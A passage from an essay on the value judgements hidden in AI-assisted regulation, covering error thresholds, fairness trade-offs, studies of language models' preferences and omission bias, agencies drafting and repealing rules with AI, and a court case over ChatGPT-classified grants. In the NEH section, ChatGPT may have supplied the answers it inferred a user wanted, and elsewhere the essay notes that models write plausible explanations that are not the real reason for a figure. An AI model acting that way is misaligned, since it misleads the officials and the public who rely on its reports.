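If a missed violation is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the threshold for flagging a design is a 1/51 chance of a violation, or about 2%. If it is only five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. Suppose 1,000 designs each have a 5% chance of breaking the code. With the first ratio, the system flags all of them, and about 950 of the flags are unnecessary. With the second ratio and the same evidence, it passes all of them and misses about 50 violations.

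The formula needs only the ratio of the two costs, but an analyst could still try to put them in dollars. If an unnecessary flag costs $200, a ratio of 50 means that a missed violation costs $10,000. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, that corresponds to about a 1-in-1,400 chance of killing somebody. Engineers might be able to say whether a missing sprinkler head is that dangerous. But the $14.2 million is itself a value judgement, and there is no such figure for access.

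Unnecessary flags mostly burden applicants, while missed violations harm future tenants, so a developer and a tenants' association could agree about every probability and still disagree about how to weigh the two errors. A vendor that ships its software with a 50% cut-off has also chosen a weighting, even if the setting looks neutral, because that cut-off is correct only if missing a fire-exit violation is no worse than raising an unnecessary flag.

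Human reviewers also have thresholds, though they may not know what those thresholds are. Rudner complained that scientists made such choices "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Software at least requires a number that someone can write down and dispute. Tests like Seattle's can measure how often a system makes each error, but not how much each error matters.

### Two districts

People in a city can agree on a ratio and still disagree about fairness. Suppose a model picks buildings for fire inspections in two districts of 100 buildings each. In both, it catches 80% of the hazardous buildings and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, so it seems to treat the districts alike.

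| | North district | South district |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous buildings | 40 | 10 |
| Hazardous buildings flagged | 32 | 8 |
| Safe buildings flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 47% |
| Share of unflagged buildings that are hazardous | 13% | 2% |

A flag in the south is more likely to be wrong than right, so owners there could fairly complain that the city sends inspectors on weak grounds. Tenants in the north can complain that an unflagged building there is about five times as likely to be hazardous as an unflagged building in the south.

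The cause is the difference in how common hazards are. If b is the share of buildings that are hazardous, then

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × b) / (catch rate × b + wrong-flag rate × (1 − b))

If the catch rate and wrong-flag rate are the same in both districts, the reliability of flags must differ when b does. To make flags in the south as reliable as those in the north while still catching eight hazards, the model would have to wrongly flag an average of only 1.5 safe buildings instead of nine. A safe building in the north would then be six times as likely to get an unnecessary inspection as one in the south. The city could also make flags equally reliable by making the model worse in the north, where it would have to flag 36 of the 60 safe buildings.

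Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in general in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Both papers responded to a dispute about a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, but the mathematics applies equally to buildings.

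Kleinberg and colleagues considered models that give each building a probability instead of a flag. They required that the probabilities be accurate in each district, that hazardous buildings get the same average score in both districts, and that safe buildings do too. The example shows why an imperfect model cannot meet all three requirements. If the probabilities are accurate, the scores in each district must add up to its number of hazardous buildings. With x as the average score for hazardous buildings and y for safe ones, this means 40x + 60y = 40 in the north and 10x + 90y = 10 in the south. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model would have to be certain and right about every building.

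Better evidence reduces the conflict, since a more accurate model makes fewer errors of either kind, but it can't determine which kind of equality the city should give up in the meantime. A single threshold applied to accurate probabilities gives the lowest weighted total of errors for the chosen ratio, but it usually flags a larger share of the safe buildings in the more dangerous district. If the figures 40 and 10 come from past inspections, and inspectors used to visit the north more often, they may have recorded more hazards there partly because they looked more often.

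### Prices for lives in language models

Whoever configures a checking system sets its ratio. If an official asks a language model to compare two policies but doesn't supply a ratio, the model's ratio has to come from its training.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure these weights. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair in both orders. They then fitted a score to every outcome, on the assumption that a model picks the better of two outcomes more reliably when their scores are further apart:

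probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance of that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The scores described the preferences of large models better than those of small ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes had circular preferences, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

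To find exchange rates between lives, the researchers varied the number of lives N in each country and fitted a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the scores. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same score as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same score as one Japanese life.

On a logarithmic curve, that ratio of ten means that the model's preference between the countries is as strong as its preference for saving ten people over saving one. If the model barely responds to the number of lives, even a faint preference between countries can produce that ratio. This would still be a serious fault in a system that compares safety rules, but a different one from valuing Americans at a tenth of the Japanese.

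Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was creating the preference. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, and again found that it favored some countries. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", the model chose it every time.

Both results can be correct. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. If an official asks whether deaths in two towns matter equally, the answer will probably be yes. Asking for a ranking of 40 safety projects under a fixed budget forces the model to choose, and leanings that a neutral option would hide can affect the order. But a model with no preference must also choose, and trivial details may then determine its answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language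 models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

In the largest retest, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order hardly changed, and saving a life ranked above receiving money in every setting. However, about 61% of the outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with a ratio of 3.68.

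The rate between money and lives varied between settings by a factor of 1.89. If an agency's value of a statistical life varied that much, the second stairway in the earlier example could be worth from $142,000 to $268,000 before discounting, so it could pass or fail against a quote of $190,000. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers compared fitted scores, not sums of money. For a regulator, a value that changes with the setting may be worse than a fixed bias, which a city could measure and correct. None of the five settings was a regulation or a permit review, so the study doesn't show what a model would do in a building department.

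### A preference for doing nothing

In the first of the four studies in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to 285 Americans. According to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models usually recommended doing nothing in these thirteen, and did so more often than people, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

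Follow-up studies with 474 and 491 people found the same thing, and that most models tended to answer "no". Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite could therefore reverse a model's advice. People didn't show this second bias. The researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that Llama 3.1 had the biases after that training but not before.

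Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 218 dilemmas and 13 models in *OMIT the Action*. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its answers can't come from a view about whether the deer should be killed.

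Models gave this double "no" in between 6% and 55% of the dilemmas. The rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3, and the larger model had a lower rate in each of the three families compared. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because the researchers had kept the dilemmas on which different moral theories disagree. The average for the eight main models was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. GPT-4o, one of the models in which Cheung and colleagues had found a strong bias, gave a double "no" in only 6% of the dilemmas. Grok 4.3 said "yes" to both versions slightly more often than it said "no" to both, so newer models don't all err on the side of inaction.

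In regulation, the wording of the question determines what counts as doing nothing. If an official asks whether to repeal the two-stair rule, a model biased towards inaction will lean towards keeping it. If the rule expires unless the council renews it, the same model will tend to let it lapse. Officials who use models to look for rules to repeal choose one of these wordings, whether they think about it or not.

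Changing the instructions affects how often models give the double "no", but not always in the expected direction. When Lee and colleagues had models state a general principle before answering, the double "no" became less common on average. In Gemma 3, a small open model, it fell from 55% to 33%. When they asked models to argue against their first answer, Gemma's rate rose to 81%.

It isn't clear that a city should remove an AI system's bias toward existing rules. A rule that has been in force for decades may reflect experience that nobody wrote down, so some reluctance to change it could be wise. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that removing such biases from a model first requires an ethical choice about which ones it should have.

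### Disability

The studies of exchange rates provide little evidence about access. The 50 outcomes that Trhlik and colleagues used cover lives, money, animals, AI and world events, but not whether somebody can get into a building. The most relevant evidence comes from hiring. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Kate Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 two versions of the same résumé. One had extra achievements connected with disability, such as a leadership award and a scholarship, and so should have ranked higher. GPT-4 ranked that résumé first in only about a quarter of 60 trials, which covered six versions of it. Written instructions to avoid such bias helped, but more for some disabilities than others.

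The study tested one model, now an old one, on résumés rather than building access. A model might undervalue a disabled job applicant and still recommend generous access rules, since chatbots tend to favor generosity when asked about policy in the abstract. Cheung and colleagues found that models gave more altruistic answers than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. Still, the result is a reason for a city to test a model on pairs of real decisions, such as whether to spend $30,000 on a ramp or on a new entrance canopy, before relying on its general statements about access.

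### The defense from explicit weights

The best case for delegation is compatible with nearly all of this. A language model may have odd and unstable values, but a public authority can supply the values instead. A city council could hold hearings, vote that a missed exit violation counts 50 times as much as an unnecessary flag, and publish the number. Like a tape measure, a system that then flagged every design with more than a 2% chance of a violation would seem to add no values of its own.

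This defense has considerable merit. The US Justice Department did something similar when it capped the cost of an accessible route at 20% of the cost of the alteration, and nobody thinks an accountant who calculates the 20% is making disability policy. Published weights would also be more transparent than a human reviewer's private habits. But the defense depends on several conditions, some of them hard to meet.

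The weights have to cover the whole decision. If the council sets how much a death counts but not a discount rate, the system will pick a rate itself or not discount at all. Mazeika and colleagues tested how GPT-4o discounts money by having it choose between $1,000 immediately and various sums up to five years later. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. The federal agencies described earlier use a constant rate, so a model left to choose how to discount could apply a method that no agency had chosen.

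The system also has to apply the weights it receives. A formula does this reliably, but the evidence on language models is mixed. Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was about six times the gap between countries. An optimized prompt reduced it to about twice the gap between countries. Imitating a country's respondents is harder than applying a stated weight, so this test may understate how well models apply weights.

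Retraining worked better. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. It still disagreed with the majority on about one choice in eleven. The assembly's preferences also had no public authority, because a language model played its members, who were drawn from census data.

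Weights written in words are riskier than numbers because the system has to turn a phrase like "substantial weight" into a quantity. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines this step by having a model read a person's description of what they want and put values on different offers. The difference between the values of two offers should equal the price change that would make the person indifferent between them, but, as the title indicates, the model's answers are inconsistent with each other. A council can avoid most of this problem by using the model only to estimate how likely a violation is, and a short published formula to compare that estimate with the threshold. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labor, and it is easy to audit because rewording a request shouldn't change the estimate.

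Even then, the estimates can contain value judgements, as Douglas's example of the pathologists shows. Suppose reviewers used to approve slightly steep ramps because owners complained about the cost of rebuilding them. A system trained on those approvals will give steep ramps a low probability of violation, and the council's 2% threshold will let them through. The council would not get the policy it voted for, even though the arithmetic was correct. To prevent this, the council would have to specify how to label doubtful cases as well as how to weigh errors.

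Somebody also has to choose which options to compare, because weights can only rank the options they are applied to. If a model proposes the options too, it influences the result before any weighing starts. For example, a model that compares one stairway with two may never mention the self-closing doors that the Dutch study found most cost-effective.

Finally, the authority must have the right to set the weights and actually set them. A building department that leaves a vendor's default in place hasn't done so, even if it has the power to. The defense is weakest for open-ended requirements, where the law deliberately leaves the balance open. Congress could have put a number on "readily achievable" and didn't, so anyone who supplies one to make the software work is deciding in advance what Congress left to be decided case by case.

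## How AI systems draft and repeal regulations

Once a council has chosen its weights, it has to write them into a rule, and officials have begun to use language models for that too. The best-documented cases come from the US federal government, which makes some rules for buildings, although it doesn't write most building codes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has a national code for factory-built homes, which has long required two outside doors in each home, and the Department of Transportation sets accessibility standards for train stations.

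A federal agency makes a rule in a fixed series of steps. It chooses a subject, then drafts the legal text and a preamble giving the reasons. A White House office reviews the important drafts. The agency publishes the proposal, invites public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule signed by an official. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. An AI system could do part of the work at any step, and its influence would be much easier to notice at some steps than at others.

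### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 the Transportation Department showed more than 100 of its staff how to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. According to ProPublica, which revealed the plan in January 2026, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency uses to announce a rule it plans to make. One employee recalled that the text of the rule seemed to be missing.

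The missing text makes the 80% to 90% figure less impressive. In a typical notice the preamble is much longer than the rule, so a model could write nine out of ten pages without writing any of the law. Staff remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". But courts judge a rule largely by the reasons the agency gives for it, and those reasons are mostly in the preamble. The part of rulemaking that the presenter proposed to automate includes arguments like the Justice Department's that a larger toilet room is worth $2.20 a visit to a wheelchair user.

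Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January that a rule should go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. According to notes of the meeting, he also said the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough."

As in Rudner's example of drugs and belt buckles, how good a rule has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong, and this department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Zerzan may only have meant that staff polish their documents too much. But if "good enough" applies to the content of safety rules, it is a value judgement about how many errors the public should accept for the sake of speed. Passengers could hardly have noticed that judgement, since they learned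 of the meeting only because somebody showed the notes to a reporter.

Several employees who saw the demonstration objected. They said that writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Another understood that staff would be left to proofread the AI's work. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department has also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, which leaves fewer people to proofread the drafts.

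It is unclear how far the plan has gone. One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that had not yet been published. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules this way, but two of the administration's technology officials were skeptical, and one attributed it to marketing. In *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a May memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) wrote that it was still unknown whether a rule produced this way would survive a court challenge.

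### Choosing which rules to repeal

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump had set up that January, pitched HUD an AI tool for reviewing regulations. The tool was called SweetREX and named after a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the presentation and the staff instructions, which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom-of-information requests. SweetREX would analyze every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and staff would make the final decisions.

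The tool's proposals were more than advice, because the instructions told staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case" and that anyone who disagreed should enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. This default determines what happens to any proposed deletion that staff don't examine. Suppose the tool proposes to delete 1,000 provisions and staff have time to examine 100. With the same recommendations and equally diligent staff, the other 900 would be deleted if elimination were the default, but kept if staff had to justify each deletion.

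A preference for repeal isn't improper in itself. Voters can elect a government that wants fewer rules, and some legislatures make rules expire unless somebody renews them. But those laws are public, whereas SweetREX's default was in internal instructions that HUD's staff could see but a tenant reading a proposed repeal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, could not. The default might also have influenced the recommendations if the model received similar instructions, because language models tend to go along with what their users seem to want.

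The criterion for deletion also left much to judgement. The goal was to remove provisions that might be overreach or "impose unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress has legislated". Read literally, this could cover most of the numbers in federal regulations, because Congress usually leaves numbers to the agencies. Examples include the Justice Department's 20% limit on the cost of an accessible route and HUD's requirement of two doors. Somebody has to decide whether the second door is a necessary burden, which is the same kind of judgement as in the argument about second stairways, and here a language model produces the first answer.

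The tool had no option to strengthen a rule or replace it with a better one. A reviewer who thought a factory-built home needed a better smoke alarm more than a second door would have had to raise this without prompting from the software.

Whether HUD ever used SweetREX is unconfirmed. The department didn't answer FedScoop's questions, and its public list of AI uses doesn't include the tool. A person familiar with the documents said nobody could tell from the Federal Register whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations.

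DOGE's plans went well beyond housing. A presentation leaked in July 2025 called for using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to ProPublica. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has since reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. States have similar programs. Ohio has used an AI tool to search its administrative code for rules to cut, and in July 2025 Virginia's then-governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations. State reviews could matter more for buildings than federal ones, because most building codes are state or local law.

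### The prompt and the draft

After an agency picks a subject, the wording of an official's prompt can affect which arguments the model presents. An official who asks it to explain why a six-story apartment building doesn't need a second stair will probably get a competent case for one side. Asking for the strongest arguments on both sides would make the model more likely to include the firefighters' point about hoses in the stairway. A superior who reads only the model's answer may not know what the official asked.

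Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recommends that anyone reviewing a model's output also see the prompts. He wants agencies to instruct models to give counterarguments and flag uncertainty, and to avoid prompts that contain the desired conclusion. He also suggests asking a model the same question several times, since chance affects its answers. Disagreement between the answers would be a useful warning, but agreement is only limited reassurance because a slanted question can repeatedly produce the same slanted answer.

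A draft can also contain value judgements that nobody requested. If an official doesn't specify a discount rate for a stair rule, the model might choose 7% and explain the choice in one smooth sentence. An economist at the agency would probably notice the choice, but someone proofreading for errors might well miss it because the sentence contains none.

Omissions are harder still to catch. Skerry's examples of value judgements in rulemaking include deciding how much weight to give benefits, such as clean air, that nobody can put a number on. If a draft of the toilet rule had left out the humiliation of needing another person's help, the costs and the priced benefits would still have added up correctly. A wheelchair user would have noticed the omission immediately on reading the proposal, but could not have read it until the agency published it.

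Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." This is a good reply to the remark about word salad, because an official who has to write down why a rule is worth its cost may discover that the reasons are weak. Senior officials have always signed documents that other people wrote, but they could ask the junior lawyer who wrote the paragraph why it uses 7%, and the lawyer could say who had told them to. A model will also produce an explanation if asked, but the explanation may be plausible without being the real reason for the figure.

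### Sorting public comments

The case for AI is strongest in handling public comments, where agencies have used software for years. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said at a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. He said language software can do the same job quickly and "rather effectively" (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

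DOGE estimated in a presentation to HUD that lawyers and policy staff need about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments, and that SweetREX would need 2.4 hours. Thirty-six hours is 1.3 seconds per comment, so nobody could be reading them all. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the baseline was "wildly incorrect" and that the review often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. SweetREX may well save a lot of time, but the presentation doesn't show how much.

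Sorting comments requires categories, and whoever chooses them makes a judgement about what matters. If the categories for a stair rule are cost, fire safety and housing supply, a letter from someone who can't use stairs may end up under "other". At the panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights raised the cruder possibility that officials could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race, gender or another protected characteristic. A commenter might notice that the final rule never addresses their point, but they would need to see the model's instructions to find out why.

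The number of comments can also mislead. Skerry recounts that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. A system that counted the comments on each side would have made opposition look overwhelming to the board. Federal rulemaking law requires agencies to answer the significant points in comments and doesn't treat comments as votes. A single engineer's letter can raise a significant point that thousands of form letters miss.

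This makes the software difficult to check. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 comments raise an important technical objection, and that an official reads 100 comments at random to see whether the model summarized them properly. The sample has about a 98% chance of containing none of the 20. Ascher proposes a better test, in which staff pick out comments that they independently consider significant and see whether the summary covers them. Agencies could also run the model on old rulemakings and compare its summary with the one their staff wrote at the time. Neither test would show whether the staff had recognized the right comments as significant. If an agency can't find a workable test, Ascher thinks it may have to do without the tool, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency didn't answer an important comment.

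### What counts as a reason

Agency lawyers review a draft mainly to make sure it would survive in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Over time, courts have interpreted this to require reasoned decision-making, which means an agency must look at the relevant evidence, consider the important aspects of the problem, and explain how it got from the evidence to its decision.

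The leading case on repealing regulations is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the Transportation Department's car safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that manufacturers would fit detachable belts and that many drivers would detach them. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because, even if the agency was right about the belts, it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that followed a tool offering only "keep, delete, or partial delete" could easily make the same mistake.

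The reasons an agency gives must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it wasn't the real one. Language models make such explanations easy to produce. An official who has already decided to repeal a rule can have a model write a respectable justification, with citations, in a minute, and a lawyer who reads only the justification may find nothing wrong with it.

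Lauren McFerran, who runs the AFL-CIO labor federation's Tech Institute, told the July panel that advanced AI systems pose a further problem because nobody necessarily knows how they reach a result. This objection seems weaker. Judges can't see how an official reached a decision either, and they usually rely on the stated reasons and the evidence behind them. If a model suggests self-closing apartment doors, and engineers at the agency then look at the fire data and explain why the doors are worth the money, it shouldn't matter much where the idea came from. McFerran's objection is stronger when the agency can offer only the model's output.

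According to Ascher, a lawyer can tell whether a model has correctly judged that a rule fits a particular case, but would struggle to confirm that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent. SweetREX's instructions listed *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) as a reference for determining compliance. In that case, the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The former Labor Department employee called using the decision to determine compliance infeasible, because it only sketches how Congress may have left a choice to an agency.

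Requiring reasoned decision-making catches many careless value judgements, but it doesn't test whether the values are right. A court will usually accept either a strict stair rule or a lax one if the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. The Administrative Procedure Act applies only to federal agencies. States have their own versions, and the Act doesn't cover the private committees that write model building codes.

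### The humanities grants

The most detailed public account of officials letting a language model sort government decisions is a court judgment about grants rather than regulations. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled on May 7, 2026 that the government had broken the law when it terminated more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded the grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, museums and other organizations.

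Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH's staff rated each grant by how strongly it was connected with DEI. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over, though neither had any experience in government or in awarding grants. For each grant that the staff had rated as not connected with DEI, Fox pasted its short description into ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

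ChatGPT classified several of the projects as DEI, including a history of how plastics companies persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, the restoration of Albany's oldest Dutch colonial house, and a whaling museum that had promised an "inclusive" exhibit. It also classified a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a program of war literature for veterans and the public in West Texas, because that program "focuses on veterans".

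McMahon suspected that ChatGPT was supplying the answers it inferred Fox wanted. That is possible, but nobody tested it, for example by asking the question from the opposite direction. The wording alone explains a good deal, because almost anything relates "at all" to diversity on a generous reading. Many of the answers may have been fair responses to a bad question. Because Fox left the term undefined, ChatGPT made the main value judgement, which was what the government should count as objectionable, and no official ever decided that preserving Dutch architecture was objectionable.

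The people who could have noticed were badly placed to act. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received a spreadsheet containing the explanations, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. He saw that some made no sense and wrote to Fox that grants with no DEI component should continue, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The termination letters went out over McDonald's name, and he testified that he hadn't typed the signature himself and presumed that DOGE had. A signature is supposed to show that a responsible person has accepted a decision, but this one showed only that McDonald had let DOGE use his name.

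In court, the government argued that if the classifications discriminated against certain viewpoints, ChatGPT was responsible. McMahon rejected this entirely. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government couldn't identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. She wrote that when the government adopts such classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the chatbot.

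She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment because they punished grantees for viewpoints the government disliked. She also held that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because they singled out projects about particular races, religions and sexes, and that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants. Even if ChatGPT had identified DEI projects perfectly and never flagged a whaling museum, the criterion would still have been unconstitutional, and Fox and Cavanaugh would still have had no authority to apply it.

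The ruling is a limited guide to rulemaking. McMahon didn't rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, so she didn't decide whether reasons written by a language model can satisfy the requirement of reasoned decision-making. As a trial judge's decision, the ruling also doesn't bind other courts. And the public can comment on a proposed rule before it takes effect, while the grantees had no such chance to object. The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the case was still ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

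The reasoning on attribution would carry over fairly easily, though. Ascher (2026) concludes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that language models are tools, not decision-makers, and that agencies that treat them as decision-makers risk losing in court. If HUD deleted the two-door rule because SweetREX recommended it, the department would find it hard to argue that the recommendation was somebody else's. The government would then have to answer for the result, but it would still be unclear which official was to blame, or whether any official had considered the two-door requirement.

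The grantees also needed a lawsuit to learn what had happened. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a proper search, it produced about 3,700 more, which described the use of ChatGPT. Most people who lose something under a new regulation won't have a team of lawyers and a court order to obtain the spreadsheets.

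### Whether agencies should draft with AI at all

In Skerry's summary of *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that AI could make regulators more effective and efficient, and could help them decide whether to adopt or revise a proposal by comparing more variables and assumptions than people can. Other supporters suggest using AI to find patterns in large bodies of data that show where standards are needed. The Food and Drug Administration began experimenting with this in 2016 and found previously undetected links between certain drugs and harmful reactions.

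Building rules could benefit in the same way. Pew's researchers had to infer which New York buildings had one stairway. A model that could read old floor plans and thousands of fire reports might identify those buildings and show how often a second stairway had helped anyone escape. This would improve the evidence without deciding how much a life is worth. It is a much better use of the technology than asking for a finished rule from a few keywords.

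Public Citizen thinks the government shouldn't use AI in rulemaking at all, but it recommends safeguards because it expects agencies to use it anyway. Skerry argues that checking a model's work properly would probably take longer than having experts do the work, since they would need to verify every source and also find whatever the model had missed. This is convincing for tasks such as confirming that a model hasn't overlooked an important study, which can take as long as searching from scratch. It is less convincing for confirming that a cited study exists, which takes a minute. Ascher similarly says agencies shouldn't use a model where checking the answer is as much work as producing it.

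Skerry also compares language models to the predictive text on a phone, which badly understates what current models can do. Any objection that rests on their mistakes will weaken as they make fewer, but her argument about values doesn't depend on mistakes. She cites the philosopher Martin Peterson, who holds that AI can imitate human decisions but can't make moral ones. If Peterson is right, a draft written by a model would still contain a discount rate and a list of the benefits that count, so it would contain the results of value judgements that nobody had made. If he is wrong, a model that no voter chose has made those judgements. Either way, an official has to find those choices in the draft and make them again, which is harder when the draft reads well.

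The strongest argument for using AI anyway is that slow rulemaking also hurts people. The Justice Department gave its first notice of new accessibility standards in 2004 and issued them in 2010. During those six years, builders could still install toilet rooms that some wheelchair users couldn't use without help. If a model could safely have shortened the process by a year, refusing to use it would have harmed people, though nobody would have had to take responsibility for that harm. Skerry doubts that drafting causes the delay. In her view, agencies already know what needs regulating, and the main obstacle is corporate and political opposition. If so, faster drafting would most help the rules that face the least organized opposition, which would tend to favor builders over disabled tenants, who are rarely as well organized.

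Dooling and Ascher would both let agencies use AI with care. Dooling told ProPublica that it makes sense to try these tools, but with "a lot of skepticism", because producing many words doesn't amount to making a good decision. Ascher would treat a model like a junior employee who can research, summarize arguments and draft, but whose work a manager must review. He would have more senior staff review work where a mistake could change the substance of a rule. He regards plans to automate most of the work on a rule, like DOGE's and the Transportation Department's, with "extreme skepticism".

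He also argues that an agency should generate no more text than its staff can properly evaluate. At 20 minutes a draft, one employee with Gemini could produce 24 draft rules in an eight-hour day. If a lawyer, an economist and an engineer need a week to examine each one, the department could get through the drafts only as fast as those three can review them, unless it skipped their review.

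## How AI systems check building plans, and how often they are wrong

After a rule takes effect, someone has to check every new design against it. According to the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, the city's building codes contain thousands of requirements, and each round of review adds a month or more. The median application for a small residential building in Seattle goes through plan review almost four times. Cities are buying AI systems mainly to avoid some of those rounds, but a system that saves a month may not be worth using if it overlooks a missing smoke alarm.

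### From a drawing to a pass or fail

To check a plan against Washington's proposed limit of 20 feet between an apartment door and the exit stairway, an AI system first identifies which lines in the drawing are walls, doors and stairs. It then extracts the facts the rule depends on, such as the scale, the room labels and the distance along the corridor. Separately, a programmer or a language model turns the rule into code that tests whether each distance is 20 feet or less. The system runs this test and either reports a pass or a fail or refers the case to a person. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) proposes using the system's confidence to decide which cases go to a person, so somebody has to set a threshold here too.

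AI systems can read a plan more easily if the architect submits a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional digital model in which each door has a label and a recorded width. But architects and engineers still coordinate most of their work through flat drawings, according to *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026). *AEC-Bench* tested AI agents on 196 tasks using real construction documents, such as finding references to details that don't exist. The agents often failed before they began reasoning about the task, because they couldn't find the right sheet.

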